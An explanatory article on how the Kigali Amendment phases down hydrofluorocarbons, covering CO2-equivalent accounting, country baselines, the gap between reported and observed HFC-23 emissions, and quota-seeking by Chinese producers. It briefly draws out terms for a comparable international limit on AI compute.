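# How the Kigali Amendment Phases Down Hydrofluorocarbons, and What Its Design Offers for International Limits on AI

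## The Kigali Amendment and the treaty it extends

The Kigali Amendment is an international agreement to cut the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. It amends the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Each country has binding limits that fall in steps to 15 or 20 per cent of its starting level, with the last steps due in 2047. Because some HFC use may continue indefinitely, people call this a phase-down rather than a phase-out.

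### Why an ozone treaty took on HFCs

A refrigerator moves heat by evaporating a fluid in one place and condensing it in another. From the 1930s on, that fluid was often a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, industry replaced them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete it. But tonne for tonne, some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide.

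The HFC problem was in good part a side effect of the treaty's success. HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. It grew mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, but also because the number of cooling appliances was rising. The Secretariat estimates that HFCs still make up only about 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the July draft of the briefing, attributed 91 per cent of HFC emissions in 2020 to refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Most of the rest came from foams, aerosols, solvents and fire protection.

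HFCs were the first gases in the Protocol that do not themselves deplete ozone. The legal basis for including them is the Vienna Convention of 1985, the Protocol's parent treaty, which obliges countries to protect health and the environment against adverse effects. The parties interpreted this obligation to cover changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

The better explanation for controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol is probably practical. The UN climate treaties deal with emissions, and HFC emissions are mostly small leaks from an enormous number of appliances, which nobody can measure directly. Production is much easier to monitor because the gas leaves factories in bulk and crosses borders in containers. Since HFCs must be made before they can leak, a cap on production also limits emissions, with a delay of up to the lifetime of the equipment. Substitutes already existed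 for many uses, though not all, and the Montreal Protocol already had a reporting system and a fund. An article of the amendment also keeps HFCs within the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol.

HFC-23 is an exception. It is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, so a limit on sales would do little about it. The amendment therefore requires producing countries to destroy it at the plant as far as practicable. This emissions rule has been hard to verify. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties were still discussing a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries declare and the amounts that scientists observe in the atmosphere.

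### Parties, production and consumption

A party is a state or regional economic organisation, such as the European Union, that has joined the treaty. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties. A country can be a party to the Protocol without having accepted the Kigali Amendment, and for now such a country has no HFC limits.

An Article 5 party is a developing country that may meet the limits later than others. Under the consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), a developing country qualified if its yearly consumption of CFCs and halons (gases for fighting fires) was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the Protocol entered into force for it, or at some later time before 1 January 1999. For a country of 50 million people, the threshold was 15,000 tonnes a year. The test does not count HFCs, so a country's place in the Kigali timetables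 depends on how much it consumed, decades ago, of gases that the world has since largely abandoned.

Article 5 countries also receive money from the Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute, to cover the agreed extra costs of meeting their obligations. For 2027 to 2029, the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund, of which $360 million is new and $335 million carries over from earlier years.

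The two quantities under limit have narrower meanings than the everyday words:

*Production* = amount made − amount destroyed by approved methods − amount used up as feedstock for other chemicals

*Consumption* = production + imports − exports

Take a country that makes 1,000 tonnes of an HFC in a year:

- Production: 1,000 made − 50 destroyed − 150 used as feedstock = 800 tonnes
- Net trade: 300 imported − 500 exported = −200 tonnes
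- Consumption: 800 − 200 = 600 tonnes

The Kigali Amendment sets its HFC limits in tonnes of CO2-equivalent. To calculate their totals, governments multiply the tonnage of each HFC by its global warming potential (GWP), which is its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, and add the results.

Consumption in this sense measures supply, which can differ substantially from use. Gas that an importer buys in December and stores in a warehouse counts in full that year, while gas that leaks from a fifteen-year-old freezer does not count because it was already counted when it was new. Recycled gas does not count as production. The treaty's definition of a controlled substance also excludes gas inside a finished product, so a country that imports air conditioners already filled with HFC records no HFC imports for them, and the gas counts toward the consumption of the country that filled them.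 The definition is nonetheless simple to apply, since consumption in a country without an HFC factory is imports minus exports, which a competent customs service can count.

Limiting both production and consumption is useful because the two can differ widely in a single country, even though they should be equal worldwide, where imports and exports cancel out. A producer that exports everything it makes has a consumption of zero, so under a consumption limit alone, only its customers' import limits would restrain its factories. With both limits, each tonne traded internationally falls under one country's production cap and another's consumption cap, and each country's figures can be used to check the other's.

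### Amendments and adjustments

The parties can change the Protocol in two ways, and the difference matters for any limit meant to tighten over time.

An *amendment* adds new obligations, typically for new substances, and binds only the parties that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept it under their own law. The Kigali Amendment needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, according to the text that Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published as *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). For each later party, it takes effect on the ninetieth day after that party deposits its ratification. Madagascar, for instance, ratified on 10 August 2026, and the amendment entered into force for it on 8 November, as the International Institute of Refrigeration noted in *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). A country may ratify Kigali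 only if it has already ratified the previous amendment, agreed in Beijing in 1999, or ratifies both at the same time.

An *adjustment* changes the limits on substances that the treaty already controls, and it needs no ratification. The Secretariat must circulate the proposed text at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN, as the treaty's depositary, notifies them.

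At their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties agreed on both a set of adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments became binding on every party on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, while countries had to ratify the amendment one by one.

For HFCs, a country takes the politically hard step of ratification only once. After it has ratified Kigali, the other parties can speed up its cuts, or revise the GWP values behind its limits, without new approval from its parliament. The double majority prevents either developing or developed countries from imposing a faster schedule on the other group. These changes don't apply to a country that has not ratified, since it has no HFC limits to adjust.

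### How the parts depend on one another

The amendment first needs a common unit, tonnes of CO2-equivalent, because countries use many different HFCs and a limit needs one number. Each country's baseline, the reference quantity for its limits, is mostly an average of past years in that unit. The timetable sets each limit as a percentage of the baseline, so a mistake in the baseline affects every later limit. If a developing country's true baseline was 10 million tonnes but it reported 11 million, its limit on the main developing-country timetable would be 9.9 million tonnes instead of 9 million in 2029, and 2.2 million instead of 2 million in 2045.

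Checking whether the country keeps to these limits requires import and export figures, which come from licences. Certain uses are exempt from the limits, which works only if officials can use their records to tell exempt gas from the rest. These rules apply only to countries that have joined, so a ban on HFC trade with non-members is due to begin in 2033. Without this ban, a country could stay out, face no limit, and still trade HFCs with members.

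### Ratification and results so far

By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties, representing over 92 per cent of the world's population, had ratified the amendment. The count reached 176 by mid-November, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 parties that had not ratified included Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Progress is slow but steady. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) put the official count at 169 a year earlier. Universal membership is a realistic prospect, since 197 parties have ratified every earlier amendment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

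The projected climate benefit depends on an estimate of how fast HFC use would have grown without limits. The Secretariat relies on 2022 work by Guus Velders and colleagues, who estimated that emissions without the amendment would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The agreed schedule should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes in total by 2050, which would avoid about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

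The Montreal Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100 if countries comply, excluding the effect of HFC-23. Officials often quote the upper figure. The next assessment, due at the end of 2026, may revise the range. The Secretariat also cites about 1°C, but roughly half of that would come from more energy-efficient cooling equipment, which the amendment does not require.

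World production and consumption of HFCs, the quantities the amendment limits, both peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. They fell partly because the limit for most developed countries dropped from 90 to 60 per cent of baseline in 2024 and, according to the Secretariat's July draft, all but one developed country is meeting its targets.

More surprisingly, developing countries' production and consumption peaked in 2022, before any of their limits applied. The Secretariat calls this "a significant achievement", and it may be, but some of the fall could also come from the end of an incentive to import. For most of these countries the baseline is partly an average of 2020, 2021 and 2022, so every extra tonne that a country imported in those years raised its later limits. World totals are not enough to show how much of the fall this explains. A peak in consumption also doesn't mean that emissions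 have peaked, because gas already in equipment will keep leaking for years.

### The terms for a limit on AI

A comparable limit on artificial intelligence would need its own countable quantities. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and training runs are usually measured by the total number of FLOP they took. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. An *AI chip* is a processor that can do very large numbers of these operations in parallel. Because chips vary in power, analysts often count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. The H100 is a data-centre chip from 2022, and 100 chips that are each twice as powerful count as 200 H100-equivalents. A phased limit on AI would be an agreement that caps some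 such quantity for each country, or caps what AI systems are able to do, and then changes the cap on dates fixed in advance. The cap could begin as a freeze, as it did for developing countries under Kigali, or as a ceiling that rises more slowly than the industry would grow by itself.

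## Counting gases in CO2-equivalent tonnes

HFCs differ so widely in their effect on the climate that a cap in plain tonnes would limit warming poorly. The Kigali Amendment therefore gives each gas a fixed weight, its global warming potential over 100 years. It lists the gases in Annex F, which it added to the Montreal Protocol. In the treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Group I of the annex contains 17 HFCs, Group II contains only HFC-23, and the weights range from 53 to 14,800.

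| Gas | GWP | Gas | GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 (Group II) | 14,800 | HFC-134 | 1,100 |
| HFC-236fa | 9,810 | HFC-245fa | 1,030 |
| HFC-143a | 4,470 | HFC-365mfc | 794 |
| HFC-125 | 3,500 | HFC-245ca | 693 |
| HFC-227ea | 3,220 | HFC-32 | 675 |
| HFC-43-10mee | 1,640 | HFC-143 | 353 |
| HFC-134a | 1,430 | HFC-152a | 124 |
| HFC-236ea | 1,370 | HFC-41 | 92 |
| HFC-236cb | 1,340 | HFC-152 | 53 |

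HFC-134a is common in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Many room air conditioners use R-410A, a blend that is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125 by mass. Annex F does not list blends. To weigh one, officials average the GWPs of its ingredients in proportion to their mass, a rule set out in OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a fact sheet from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). For 100 tonnes of each refrigerant:

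- HFC-134a: 100 × 1,430 = 143,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent
- R-410A: the GWP is (0.5 × 675) + (0.5 × 3,500) = 2,087.5, or about 2,088, so 100 tonnes count as 208,750 tonnes of CO2-equivalent

A tonne of R-410A thus uses up as much of a country's limit as 1.46 tonnes of HFC-134a. The calculation is easy, but officials have to know what is in the cylinders. If an importer declares those 100 tonnes of R-410A as pure HFC-32, the country will record 67,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent and miss two thirds of the total.

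### One basket or a limit for each gas

Each country has one limit for all the gases in Annex F. UNEP calls this a "basket approach" and says it lets each party respond in its own way. The government can decide which gases to cut first, and it can meet a lower limit by switching to gases with less warming effect, without using fewer tonnes of gas.

Suppose that a developing country's baseline consists entirely of 100 tonnes of R-410A a year. (Real baselines also include an allowance for HCFCs.) On the main developing-country timetable, the country could use either of these quantities at each step:

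| From | Limit, % of baseline | Limit, tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Tonnes if all R-410A | Tonnes if all HFC-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 90 | 187,875 | 90 | 278 |
| 2035 | 70 | 146,125 | 70 | 216 |
| 2040 | 50 | 104,375 | 50 | 155 |
| 2045 | 20 | 41,750 | 20 | 62 |

It could also mix the two. In 2035, replacing about 44 of the 100 tonnes with HFC-32 would be enough. If it switched completely, its air-conditioning industry could use 50% more gas in 2040 than at the start and still comply. The limit is on warming, and the warming has fallen, so this isn't a loophole. But HFC-32 has about a third of the GWP of R-410A, and the last step requires a cut of four fifths, so by 2045 the country would need either less gas or another replacement.

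A limit in plain tonnes would give no credit for this switch. It would even let a country move from HFC-134a to R-410A, which warms the climate more, without penalty.

Separate limits for each gas would be more precise. Negotiators would not need to agree on GWPs, and they could set a fast schedule for gases with good substitutes and a slow one for the rest. But they would have to negotiate at least 17 schedules, and countries would need a baseline for every gas. A country that used no HFC-32 in its baseline years would get a limit of zero for it, which would rule out the switch in the table. Separate limits would also create more demand for exemptions. The Ozone Secretariat notes that some fire-suppression systems, such as those on aircraft, still lack fully viable alternatives. With a single basket, a country can keep using HFCs in these systems and cut more elsewhere.

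The Protocol's older controls are a compromise between the two. They sort ozone-depleting substances into several groups, and within each group governments weight the tonnage by ozone-depleting potential, a measure of harm to the ozone layer. A country can trade one gas against another within a group but not across groups. Kigali went further and put nearly all HFCs in commercial use into one group.

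The basket's main weakness is that countries will probably make the easy cuts first and leave the hardest uses until the end. For developing countries, the last scheduled cut is the largest. The unit also covers only the gas itself. If a new refrigerant made air conditioners less efficient, power stations might emit more carbon dioxide, but the country's HFC figures would not change.

### Why the treaty fixes the values

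Scientists revise GWPs regularly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, put HFC-134a at 1,300 in 1995, 1,430 in 2007 and 1,300 again in 2014, according to OzonAction's *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants*. The panel's Sixth Assessment raised it to 1,530, a figure reproduced in the trade leaflet *Refrigerants*. The treaty uses the 2007 values.

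Without fixed values, a government could choose whichever assessment made its figures look best, and a country's consumption could appear to rise or fall when only the science had changed. Fixed values also let manufacturers calculate years ahead how much of a gas a limit will allow. EFCTC's *Learn About Selecting and Using GWP values for Refrigerants* (2021), from an association of European fluorocarbon producers, similarly advises companies to use one set of values throughout their voluntary reports and to restate the emissions if the set changes.

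Because the treaty keeps the 2007 values, its unit drifts away from the best estimate of warming. Compared with the Sixth Assessment, it now undercounts HFC-134a and HFC-125 by about 7 per cent and HFC-32 by about 12 per cent. These gaps are small next to the uncertainty in the values. OzonAction, for example, cites a 2011 estimate for HCFC-22 of 1,790, give or take 630. For now, keeping the 2007 values seems to do little harm.

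The parties can change them by adjustment, under Article 2(9) of the Protocol. The effect on a country would depend on which gases it used in its baseline years and which it uses now. Take the country above, which moved from R-410A to HFC-32 and can use 62 tonnes a year from 2045. In the Sixth Assessment, HFC-32 has a GWP of 771 and R-410A a GWP of 2,255. If the parties applied these values to both the baseline and current use, the country could use 58 or 59 tonnes, because the GWP of HFC-32 has risen proportionally more than that of the blend it replaced. If they applied the new values only to current use, the country could use 54 tonnes.

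The treaty appears to require the first method, since parties must use the listed values for every level they calculate under the HFC article, including baselines. Even under that method, a country that chose HFC-32 because of the treaty's listed values would face a tighter limit, while others would gain. A seemingly technical correction could therefore turn into a negotiation over who gets more gas.

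The European Union's 2024 regulation is more flexible. It uses the treaty's values for HFCs but lets the European Commission update them when the IPCC publishes new ones, according to EFCTC.

Another choice is the period over which to count the warming. The 2007 assessment gave HFC-134a a GWP of 3,830 over 20 years, higher than its 100-year figure, because most of its warming comes early. EFCTC, the producers' association, argues in *Global Warming Potential* that short periods overstate the contribution of HFCs, which leave the atmosphere quickly compared with carbon dioxide. Producers have an obvious interest in that view, and people who worry most about warming in the next few decades could reasonably prefer the shorter period.

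The dispute has a limited effect on compliance with Kigali, because every limit is a percentage of a baseline measured in the same unit. If every GWP doubled, each country could use as much gas as before. Only the ratios between the gases' GWPs matter. A 20-year period would change those ratios by making short-lived gases count for more relative to long-lived ones, and so change the order in which countries had reason to cut them.

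### Gases that count as zero

HCFCs have their own phase-out and do not count towards the HFC limits, but they need GWPs too because part of a country's past HCFC use goes into its HFC baseline. The treaty gives values for eight of them, including 1,810 for HCFC-22. Most of the dozens of other HCFCs have no listed value, and the treaty counts them as zero until the parties add one by adjustment.

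Counting these gases as zero makes the treaty stricter, because they appear only in the baseline. A country that once used one of them gets a smaller baseline, and so a lower limit for its HFCs. The effect is probably tiny, because the eight gases with values are the ones that the treaty marks as the most commercially viable. The treaty has a different rule for ozone: where scientists can give only a range for a gas's ozone-depleting potential, parties must use the highest value in it.

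Annex F does not list hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). They are chemically a kind of HFC, but they break down much faster in the air and have lower GWPs, and industry has adopted them as replacements for the listed gases. A country that replaces HFC-134a with an HFO therefore subtracts all of the replaced HFC-134a from its total and adds nothing for the HFO. In a blend of HFCs and HFOs, only the HFC part counts. OzonAction notes that HFC-161, with a GWP of 12, is also absent from the annex.

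This is a strong incentive to switch, and since the gases have low GWPs, leaving them out loses little accuracy. But it also leaves HFOs without any limit. Some HFOs break down into a compound that sunlight can partly turn into HFC-23, the most potent gas on the list. This source is minor so far. Together with similar reactions of other gases, it yields less than about 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report by the treaty's expert Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. If it became a serious problem, the parties would have to amend the treaty to add HFOs, rather than just change a number.

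### Why HFC-23 has a second rule

Most HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22. The treaty is phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant. But it still permits the use of HCFC-22 to make other chemicals such as Teflon, as an opinion article in the South China Morning Post points out. Factories will therefore continue to generate HFC-23 after all HCFC-22 air conditioners have been scrapped.

HFC-23 that a factory captures and sells for use counts towards the basket, at 14,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per tonne. The duty to destroy HFC-23 applies to gas that would otherwise be vented. Since 2020, countries that make HCFCs or HFCs have had to ensure that their factories destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable", within the same year and with technology that the parties have approved. They must also report each facility's emissions, including those from leaks, vents and the destruction equipment.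 Because the duty is separate from the basket, a country cannot make up for venting HFC-23 by using less of another gas.

The word "practicable" is the weak point, because the amendment sets no percentage of HFC-23 that a factory must destroy. A country whose factories vent some of the gas can therefore argue that it has complied. The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*, a summary of an investigation by Inside Climate News, blames this wording and weak enforcement for continued emissions. A numerical standard would be easier to enforce, but it would still depend on honest measurement at the factory, and the HFC-23 figures are the least convincing in the system.

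### The gap between reported and observed emissions

According to countries' own reports, the destruction rule works very well. Their factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and emitted only 1,003 tonnes, about 4 per cent. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel added estimates for other known sources, such as the manufacture of fluoropolymers, and compared the total with the emissions that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. HFC-23 is well suited to this check because it stays in the atmosphere for so long. Its lifetime is 222 years, according to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, so very little disappears from one year to the next, and a rise in its concentration is a fairly direct measure of new emissions.

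| HFC-23 emissions | Tonnes a year | Million tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported from HCFC and HFC factories, 2024 | 1,003 | 15 |
| Estimated from other known sources | 500–2,500 | 7–37 |
| Inferred from the atmosphere, 2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 | 207 |
| Unexplained | about 10,000 | about 148 |

If all of the unexplained gas came from the factories that report, they would be releasing nearly half of the HFC-23 they generate.

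Measurement error is an unlikely explanation. The panel found that neither the uncertainties in the atmospheric estimates nor those in its own estimates for other sources were large enough to explain the gap. It also looked for sources it might have missed and found none large enough. The panel questioned in its report whether the countries' data are complete. Incomplete reporting is therefore the most likely explanation, although nobody has shown which factories are responsible.

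There is some reason to doubt the national figures. China reported 938 tonnes from 23 facilities in 2024, and the United States 57 tonnes from ten. India reported exactly zero, as it had for its five facilities in each of the previous three years. The panel could not fully explain why emissions per factory vary so much, or be confident that all countries use the same method.

Atmospheric stations can locate some of the missing gas. According to The Daily Climate, scientists traced 40 per cent of global emissions in 2023 to eastern China. That would be about 5,600 tonnes, while China reported 902 tonnes for the whole country. China clearly accounts for a large part of the gap, but roughly half would remain even if it corrected its figures in full.

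*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) put global emissions at a peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and at 14,000 tonnes in 2023. Factories may well have started destroying more of the gas as their countries joined the amendment, but emissions have been flat since 2022.

The gap opened around 2015. A carbon credit market that had paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23 ended that year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Some factories may have turned off their incinerators when the payments stopped, but the timing is the only evidence for this. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel told delegates that any such link would be speculative, though it knew of no new industry or source that could explain the change.

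The parties have been reluctant to press for an explanation. At their meeting in November 2025, one delegation proposed asking for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the final text left out the reference. The parties asked their expert panels for another update and invited countries to explain their methods voluntarily. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information.

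The meeting in Kigali in November 2026 went little further. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties adopted a decision that encourages countries to share emissions data based on atmospheric observations, again voluntarily, and asks the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. The parties also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, which could help find the rest of the missing gas. They could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision on the stations.

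## Setting each country's baseline

Two countries on the same timetable can face very different cuts, depending on how their baselines compare with what they actually use. The amendment has four formulas for the consumption baseline. All of them take a country's average HFC consumption over three years, weighted by GWP, and add a share of its HCFC baseline, the reference quantity for the older phase-out of HCFCs. The treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office sets these years and shares:

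| Countries | Average HFC consumption in | Plus this share of the HCFC baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% |
| Five developed-country parties in eastern Europe and central Asia | 2011–2013 | 25% |
| Developing countries, group 1 | 2020–2022 | 65% |
| Developing countries, group 2 | 2024–2026 | 65% |

For developing countries, the HCFC baseline is the average of 2009 and 2010. For developed countries it goes back to 1989.

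A country that makes HFCs also has a production baseline, calculated with the same years and shares but using production figures instead of consumption figures. The two baselines can differ widely. China exports so much of what it makes that its production baseline is 1.852 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, while its consumption baseline is 0.904 billion, according to Hu (2023), in *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation*. On Hu's figures, China accounts for about three quarters of the world's production baseline and two fifths of its consumption baseline.

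### Why HCFCs count towards an HFC baseline

During the reference years, many countries were still using HCFCs, and HFCs were the obvious replacement. A country that had barely begun to switch would have used few HFCs. A baseline that counted only HFCs would have left it little room to use the main substitute for HCFCs, even though the Protocol also required it to phase out HCFCs. Countries that had switched early would have received larger limits.

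The amendment does not explain the figure of 65 per cent, but the figure matches the HCFC timetable. Developing countries had to cut HCFCs by 35 per cent by 2020, and the next step, a cut of 67.5 per cent, came only in 2025. They could therefore still use 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline during the group 1 reference years. Developed countries were much further along in their phase-out in 2011–2013, which would explain their smaller share.

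### A freeze that permits 76 per cent growth

A hypothetical group 1 country used an average of 500 tonnes of HFC-134a and 400 tonnes of R-410A a year in 2020–2022. Its HCFC baseline is 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, which has a GWP of 1,810.

- HFC-134a: 500 × 1,430 = 715,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent
- R-410A: 400 × 2,087.5 = 835,000
- Actual HFC use: 715,000 + 835,000 = 1,550,000
- HCFC share: 0.65 × 1,000 × 1,810 = 1,176,500
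- Baseline: 1,550,000 + 1,176,500 = 2,726,500

The freeze in 2024 holds the country to 100 per cent of its baseline, which is 76 per cent more than it was using.

| Period | Limit, % of baseline | Limit, tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Compared with actual use in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100 | 2,726,500 | +76% |
| 2029–2034 | 90 | 2,453,850 | +58% |
| 2035–2039 | 70 | 1,908,550 | +23% |
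| 2040–2044 | 50 | 1,363,250 | −12% |
| From 2045 | 20 | 545,300 | −65% |

The limit doesn't fall below the country's old level of use until 2040. The last step, 20 per cent of the baseline, is about 35 per cent of what the country used. If the same figures were combined with a developed country's 15 per cent share, the baseline would be only 1.82 million tonnes.

Whether 76 per cent is too generous depends on whether the country was still using HCFCs. Suppose it was using the full 650 tonnes of HCFC-22 it was allowed. Its HFCs and HCFCs together then came to 2,726,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which equals its limit, so the freeze holds the two combined at their existing level. If the country replaced all of that HCFC-22 with the same tonnage of R-410A, its total would rise to 2.91 million tonnes, above the limit. With HFC-32, the total would fall to 1.99 million. But if the country had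 already stopped using HCFCs by 2020, the HFC average already includes their replacements, and the formula counts that part of its demand twice.

Most countries were somewhere in between. EIA (2025), a briefing by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, estimates that developing countries' HCFC use in 2020–2022 averaged 41 per cent of their HCFC baseline, well below 65 per cent. That average is less reliable than it looks, because EIA's figure for 2020, 49 per cent, covers all 147 developing countries, while its lower figures for 2021 and 2022 cover only about 125, which account for less than half of the total baseline. Even with 49 per cent in place of 65, the country above would have had a baseline of 2.44 million tonnes and room to grow by 57 per cent instead of 76.

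HCFCs make up 43 per cent of the invented country's baseline, which is not an extreme share. In EIA's table of eleven countries seeking money for their HFC plans, the share was 44 per cent for Somalia, 49 per cent for Mongolia and 60 per cent for Botswana. Serbia's share was 6 per cent, so its freeze is close to a real one.

The effect also appears in the plans that developing countries submit to the Multilateral Fund for meeting their first HFC limits. Of the 73 approved plans EIA counted, 61 set targets for 2029 that were above the country's average use in 2020–2022, even though 2029 is the year of the first cut. EIA quotes the Fund's secretariat as finding that almost all of these plans would have a "climate disbenefit" if measured against countries' most recent consumption.

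That comparison is a bit unfair to the plans, since HFC use would probably have grown in many of these countries without a limit, though how much is less certain. All eleven countries in EIA's table forecast substantial growth up to 2029, mostly 3 to 6 per cent a year, but five of them used less HFC in 2024 than their 2020–2022 average.

### Past or future reference years

The developed countries' reference years, 2011–2013, were already over when governments adopted the amendment in October 2016. Those countries could no longer change their consumption in those years, and negotiators could estimate how many tonnes each percentage represented before they agreed to it.

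A baseline drawn from past years would have been very hard for a fast-growing economy to accept. A country whose HFC use grew by 10 per cent a year, the low end of the world rate in 2016, would have used 2.4 times as much in 2021 as in 2012. Leaving the HCFC share aside, a 2011–2013 baseline would have forced that country to cut its use by more than half just to meet the freeze. Many developing countries also had no usable HFC records from those years. Using future years gave them time to grow and, at least in theory, to start recording their HFC use.

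The drawback of basing a country's baseline on its past production and imports is that it has an incentive to make or import more HFCs during the years counted. Under a three-year average, an extra 100 tonnes of HFC-134a in a single year adds 47,667 tonnes of CO2-equivalent to the baseline, even if the gas stays in a warehouse.

The HCFC share partly protects the formula from this. No group 1 country could inflate that share after 2016, because it is based on figures from 2009 and 2010. It made up 43 per cent of the baseline in the worked case. Companies knew that the rest was open to influence for three years.

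### How Chinese producers fought for quota

China made more HFCs than any other country, and its companies expected the government to divide the national limit among them according to their past sales. Before the baseline period began, some producers sped up construction of HFC plants so that they would be ready to compete for quota, according to CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), a Chinese trade press article. In 2019 alone, the industry added annual capacity of 80,000 tonnes of HFC-32, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a.

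A price war followed. Producers told the Chinese newspaper Securities Times that they had sold at a loss for three years to win quota. Juhua, one of the largest, increased its outside sales of HFCs by 45.67 per cent in 2020 while its prices fell by 31.91 per cent. Its net profit dropped from 899 million yuan in 2019 to 95 million in 2020. Just after the count closed, HFC-32 sold for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne but cost about 18,000 to make.

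Selling at a loss of 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a tonne was probably a good investment, because it earned companies future quota and they expected prices to rise once the limits made HFCs scarce. A company that sold one extra tonne at that loss in each of the three years would have lost 12,000 to 18,000 yuan in total. If its quota then followed the national timetable, it could make one extra tonne a year until 2028, 0.9 tonnes a year until 2034, and so on, for a total of 16.4 tonnes by the end of 2044. Each tonne of future quota would therefore have cost roughly 730 to 1,100 yuan.

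The producers' behaviour after the count fits this explanation. A representative of Yonghe, another producer, told Securities Times that the company had stopped making HFC-32 a month or two earlier, because its sales in the count should already have earned it about enough quota. Someone at a third company, Sanmei, asked why anyone would keep selling at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas.

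There is strong evidence that Chinese companies raised their sales to win quota, since they described the strategy themselves and it cost them money. The evidence on how much this inflated China's national baseline is much weaker. The companies were partly competing for market share, and a sale that Juhua took from Sanmei added nothing to the national total. The pandemic was also holding down demand in the same years, as Juhua's representative pointed out. The Ozone Secretariat reported that developing countries' production peaked in 2022, the last year of the group 1 count, which is consistent with producers raising output until the deadline. But without an estimate of what China would otherwise have produced, nobody can say how large the effect was.

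The Chinese government barred new capacity for five of the most widely used HFCs from 1 January 2022, as Inside Climate News reported in *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. The ban began two years before the treaty's freeze, but only after two of the three reference years were over. It exempted projects that already had approved environmental assessments, according to *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* from IGSD, an environmental policy institute. Plants for the three main HFCs were also running at less than half of their capacity, according to figures in Securities Times, so companies could raise output a great deal without building anything.

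Two rules created this incentive. The treaty's reference years rewarded China for higher output, and the expected domestic rule rewarded each company for a larger share of that output. China's government could have weakened the domestic incentive by announcing early that it would divide the quota according to sales before 2020. Companies would then have had little reason to sell at a loss, even if the treaty's formula had stayed the same.

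Group 2 countries, including India, have the same incentive now. Their baseline period runs until 31 December 2026, and the Ozone Secretariat will set their baselines from 2027, once they have reported data for all three years.

### China's margin below its limits

China has stayed far below its limits so far. At a conference of its environment ministry on 16 September 2026, officials said its total HFC production since 2024 was more than 1.185 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent below the treaty's limits, and its total use more than 0.759 billion tonnes below. Legal Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported the figures in *纪念《〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉基加利修正案》通过十周年暨2026年国际保护臭氧层日纪念大会成功召开* (2026).

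The end date of this total is unclear. If it covers 2024 and 2025, China was 32 per cent below its production limits and 42 per cent below its consumption limits. If it also includes all of 2026, the margins are 21 per cent for production and 28 per cent for consumption.

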